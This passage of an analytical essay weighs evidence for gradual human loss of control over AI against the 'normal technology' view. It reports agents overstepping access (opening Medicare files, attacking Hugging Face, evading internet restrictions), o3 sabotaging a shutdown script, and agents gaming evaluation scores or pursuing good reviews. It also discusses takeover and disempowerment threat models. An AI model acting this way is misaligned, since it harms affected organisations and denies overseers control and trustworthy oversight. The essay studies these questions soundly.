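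Many errors in open-source code surface quickly. Of the fixes that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found within 30 days, half came in the first week. But Liu and colleagues describe how an error Devin made in Firecrawl, a popular tool for collecting web pages, took 42 days to fix. Devin's code referred to a value that didn't exist, so it crashed whenever that part of the program ran.

In the same study, 22.7% of the problems that AI commits introduced were still there in the latest version of the code. The share was almost the same for problems less than three months old (21.3%) as for those more than nine months old (22.8%). This suggests developers remove most problems early or leave them for a long time, though the older and newer commits came from different tools and projects. Nearly 90% of the problems were in style or structure, such as unused variables, and a developer may reasonably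 ignore them.

Dates for both when an agent acted and when its operator found out are rarer. The clearest come from AI laboratories in 2026. Those agents were in tests or training runs, not doing commercial work, so the cases are useful only as evidence of how long discovery took.

On 18 June an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, six to eleven weeks later, and took another 10 to 40 days to tell the Australian government, on 10 September. Better monitoring would shorten the first delay, and a reporting deadline would shorten the second. Together they left the government unable to respond for 12 weeks.

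OpenAI found out faster when its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July. According to OpenAI's report, it traced the attack to its agents on 20 July, after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July. Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, much as customers noticed the false answers from Air Canada's and Cursor's chatbots.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. The break-ins went undetected for at most about four months, and Anthropic may have known about them for some time before disclosing them.

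OpenAI discovered a later incident quickly. One of its agents got around its internet restrictions on 20 September, and by 25 September the company had stopped the training run and reported the incident, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI had by then tightened its monitoring, which may have helped, but one case doesn't show that incidents are generally being discovered faster.

These companies also have unusually strong reasons to watch their agents, and staff who know how to do it. An ordinary business may keep less detailed logs, or have nobody assigned to read them. Any average of known lags is likely to be too low, because it leaves out acts nobody has discovered yet.

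## Does this support predictions of gradual loss of control?

Some AI researchers predict that people will lose control of society gradually, by handing over one task after another, rather than through a sudden takeover by a hostile machine. The evidence supports the first step in these predictions, since people are delegating more work to AI systems and in some places checking it less closely. There is much less evidence for the later steps, in which people can no longer correct the systems or take the work back.

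### Christiano: pursuing what can be measured

The AI researcher Paul Christiano made the best-known early prediction of gradual loss of control in *What failure looks like* (2019). The first part of his argument has five steps.

1. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. A campaign can test which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not which would help Bob work out whether he should.
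2. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so measurable goals pull further ahead of the rest.
3. People hand more decisions to systems that pursue measurable stand-ins for what they want, such as profit or the number of reported crimes.
4. The stand-ins come apart from the real goals. A police force could reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints.
5. People repair the measures for a while, but the repairs eventually become too complex for them, so they delegate those too.

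Rising delegation is the third step. The last two steps need separate evidence that measures are drifting away from real goals and that people are losing the ability to repair them. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* points out that the prediction also assumes AI favours measurable goals much more strongly than human institutions already do. Its author doubted that this was likely enough to worry about, but didn't consider the objections decisive.

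In the second part, Christiano considers AI systems that seek influence. Training keeps whatever performs well, and a system that wanted influence would perform well to get it. Such systems might behave well until a crisis in which many of them failed together and people could not recover. He wrote that he didn't know how often training would produce them. Delegation would make such a failure worse, but we can't tell from counts of pull requests what AI systems are pursuing.

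In a later interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he argued that people would eventually be unable to reverse mass delegation because the AI workforce would be more powerful than they were and could stop them.

### Kulveit: institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control even if AI systems never coordinated to seize power. Economies and governments mostly serve people, partly because they need human labour and partly because people vote and choose what to buy. A government funded by taxes on workers has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content. That reason would weaken if most of its revenue came from taxing AI companies' profits. People would also earn less, so businesses would have less reason to make what people want. Companies that grew rich this way could use their money to influence laws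 and public opinion, making the change harder to resist.

Besides rising delegation, the argument for gradual loss of control requires that AI replace people across most of the economy and that voting and regulation fail to make up for the bargaining power people lose. An engineer who supervises ten agents still earns a salary and can resign, so she keeps some bargaining power. The Census Bureau's figures suggest that few US firms use AI to do more than help people with their tasks, so replacement on that scale is a long way off.

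Review coverage also matters less here than in Christiano's argument. A company could check every line its agents wrote and still contribute to disempowerment by employing hardly anyone. Labour's share of national income is a better indicator, and Kulveit and colleagues note that in the United States it has stayed around 60% for over a century.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues' scenario includes only feedback that makes things worse and leaves out organised resistance. This is largely fair, although they do discuss why resistance might fail. Resistance has already had some effect. A union helped reverse job cuts at Commonwealth Bank, and California passed a law on reaching a human in customer service. Jedlička still expects the anticipation of powerful AI to cause serious social conflict.

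### Normal technology and familiar problems

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the main rival view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They compare AI to electricity, which took nearly 40 years to raise productivity noticeably because factories had to reorganise around it. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes have serious consequences. They cite a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

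Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people and organisations to stay in control, and they expect controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs. Their view depends on people being able to do that job, so it is a problem for them that Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown. They answer in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that many of the limits on an AI system are, and should be, outside the system. For example, an agent without access to the live database can't delete it, even if its user is inattentive.

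By 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan's view was holding up better on economics than on safety. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they respond to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted that economic effects had been slow but thought AI's dangers were abnormal. They agree that slow adoption doesn't protect against misuse, because attackers don't have to wait for organisations to change. They would rather strengthen society's defences through ordinary policymaking than restrict AI companies. But they concede, awkwardly for a view that relies on ordinary institutions, that the US government is bad at ordinary policymaking and has yet to act even on measures that both sides support, such as auditing.

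*AI is Not Normal Technology* adds that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first even if AI does not turn out like earlier technologies. This is a good point, since a few years of slow adoption are compatible with either outcome.

These cases can also be explained without any forecast about AI. An insurer that penalises staff for departing from a prediction has chosen a bad metric, and paying Medicare contractors out of the savings from denied claims is a familiar hazard of outsourcing. Accountability can also be weak for ordinary reasons. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that incidents like the attack on Hugging Face could go unreported unless regulators interpret the Act's reporting duty in line with its purpose. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) criticise writers who offer "sweeping visions" of AI transforming all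 of society.

This reading fits most of the documented cases. But it doesn't rule out a gradual loss of control, because Christiano expected the early stages to look much like corporate lobbying and other familiar failures.

### Does the gradual story fit any outcome?

Predictions of gradual loss of control can fit both frequent and rare agent failures. A believer can take frequent failures as a sign that control is slipping. Christiano allows for rare failures too, because a society that fixes small failures quickly may get no medium-sized warnings before a catastrophe. He thinks there may be no "discrete point where consensus recognizes that things have gone off the rails". Kulveit and colleagues add that economic growth could hide people's loss of influence.

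The objection is right about those observations. An observation supports a prediction only if it is more likely when the prediction is true than when the alternatives are. Suppose someone gives gradual loss of control a 20% chance and then observes something three times as likely under it as under the alternatives. They should raise their estimate to about 43%. If the observation is equally likely either way, as economic growth roughly is, the estimate should stay at 20%.

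But the story also implies things that could turn out false, namely that correcting AI systems will get harder and that economies will depend less on human labour. If AI did most office work for a decade while labour's share of income held steady and companies routinely took work back from it, that would be strong evidence against the story. Its main weakness is that it has no dates, so a believer can always say that the later stages haven't arrived yet.

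The normal-technology view is also hard to prove wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor say that many readers see their thesis as "almost tautological" and that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of it. A review on Jotwell, a site for legal scholarship, says the phrase "normal technology" "can contain multitudes". *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* asks whether "normal" is the right word for a future in which AI takes over most of a chief executive's decisions. Still, Narayanan and Kapoor make some predictions that could fail, including that adoption will stay slow in high-consequence work. Utah's prescription trials are consistent with this so far, since they cover renewals and acne treatments in one state.

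### The economics of verification

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, give an economic reason why delegation might outrun checking. In their working paper, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and data grow, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience:

cost to automate = *H* ÷ [*K* × (*A* + *P*)]

cost to verify = *w* × *t* ÷ *S*

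*H* is the complexity of the task, *K* is computing power, and *A* and *P* are public and private knowledge. The verifier's wage is *w*, *t* is how long the truth about the result takes to emerge, and *S* is the verifier's experience. Doubling computing power halves the cost of automation but leaves the cost of verification unchanged. Hiring more experienced verifiers may not make verification cheaper. If a verifier with twice the experience charges three times as much, verification becomes 50% more expensive.

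Catalini and colleagues define the "measurability gap" as the share of tasks that are cheap enough to automate minus the share that people can afford to check. If the shares are 70% and 50%, between 20% and 50% of tasks are cheap enough to automate but too expensive to check. A gap of zero wouldn't rule out such tasks, because the tasks that AI can do cheaply may not be the ones that people can check cheaply. Companies have an incentive to automate tasks that are too expensive to check, since they keep the gains while other people bear much of the risk.

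The conclusion depends on some strong assumptions. Once a check becomes measurable, as with a software test, Catalini and colleagues count it as execution rather than verification. Better automated tests therefore can't make verification easier in their model, so the human bottleneck is partly true by definition. They also assume that unverified work adds nothing useful, although a correct bug fix works even if nobody reads it. Their warning that AI checkers share blind spots with the agents they check is more convincing, but checkers from different companies still catch some of each other's errors.

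There seems to be no published rebuttal, but other research suggests that checking needn't stay expensive. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found scientific problems where checking an answer can take less work than producing it. On one genetics task, models almost never produced a correct answer, yet several could tell valid answers from invalid ones. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) tested Sauron, an AI checker that inspects what an agent changed and the record of its steps. With the strongest model tested, Sauron was more accurate than the best earlier checker and cost 23% less. But checkers like this need someone to specify what counts as success, which can be the hardest part of checking consequential work.

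*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) proposes measuring a "verification tax", the cost of testing, review, security checks and rework divided by the cost of generating the code. This ratio can rise even as checking gets cheaper. If generating a change costs $10 and checking it costs $20, the ratio is 2. If those costs fall to $1 and $10, the ratio rises to 10, even though checking each change costs half as much as before. When both costs are falling, a rising ratio is a problem only if the team produces so many more changes that it can't afford to check them all.

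That did happen at the firm He and colleagues studied, where pull requests grew about twice as fast as the number of reviewers. But work that is hard to check need not lead to a loss of control, because people can also accept less of it, as many open-source maintainers do. Catalini and colleagues propose ways to avoid the outcome they fear: tools that make agents' behaviour easier to inspect, simulated practice to train experts faster, and AI systems that act cautiously when oversight is weak. Catalini told MIT Sloan that limiting AI to helping human workers is unlikely to survive competitive pressure.

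### Tests that could separate the readings

Four kinds of observation would be more likely under one reading than the others.

| Observation | If people are gradually losing control | If AI is a normal technology or the problems are familiar ones |
|---|---|---|
| Response to failures | Reversing delegation gets harder over time | Organisations cut back or add safeguards |
| Measures and real outcomes | Measures improve, outcomes worsen, and repairs stop working | Measures mislead, but people can fix them |
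| Ability to take work back | Staff and skills disappear | Organisations keep both where failure is costly |
| Causes of failure | Increasingly, systems pursuing the wrong objective | Mostly poor competence or management |

Organisations can still reverse delegation, which is some evidence against a loss of control. Klarna hired people for customer service again, and human review of agents' work on GitHub seems to have recovered. But these reversals were often partial. Klarna stayed "AI-first", and Amazon and Replit kept their agents after failures but tightened controls. The evidence is also weak because Christiano expected people to cope for a while, so early reversals are consistent with his prediction. Data on whether reversals are getting slower or more expensive would be more informative, but nobody tracks this.

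Measured performance has sometimes risen without a matching gain in results. For example, AI tools increased developers' commits far more than their releases, but that doesn't show that outcomes got worse. The case of the refund agent that pursued good reviews is closer to what Christiano described, but it is poorly documented. Overall, this test slightly favours the view that these are ordinary bad metrics. We can't conclude much from it while companies publish how many chats their AI resolved but not how many customers got the right answer.

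The most worrying evidence is about whether people could take the work back. In Sankaranarayanan's experiment, most people who had used AI without restrictions couldn't maintain their software without it. Catalini and colleagues cite research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to other workers. The losses were concentrated where AI mostly replaced human work and didn't appear where it mostly assisted people. In an August 2026 update, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen put this group's employment 19% below that of its peers. This fits the prediction by Kulveit and colleagues that people will stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over.

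Radiology is a counterexample. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models but has hired 55% more radiologists in the nine years since the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training them. Headcount doesn't prove that people could work as well without AI. To find out, an organisation could switch its agents off for a day and see how much of the work its staff can still do. Without such drills, the evidence suggests, on balance, that people are losing ability in software, and it doesn't cover most other fields.

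The causes of failures matter because better models should make fewer mistakes from incompetence but may pursue a wrong objective more effectively. Most of the known failures in business seem to come from incompetence or careless permissions. For example, Cursor's support bot invented a policy, with no sign that it gained anything. The clearest cases of a wrong objective come from AI laboratories. METR's investigation in August 2026 found that the agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation would score them. In a 2025 experiment that Catalini and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs while working on maths problems, and in 7 of 100 when told to allow the shutdown. The researchers attributed this mainly to training that rewards finishing tasks, not to a wish to survive.

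These cases show that agents can pursue the wrong objective, but not that this is common in ordinary businesses. Repeating the same task many times would help to distinguish a wrong objective from other causes of error. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) reports that Kapoor and Narayanan have proposed measuring agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, which also requires more than a single success rate. A careless refund agent should pay some customers too much and others too little, whereas nearly all the errors of an agent pursuing good reviews will favour the customer. A misread policy could produce the same pattern, so the company would also have to hide the reviews from the agent and see whether the overpayments stopped.
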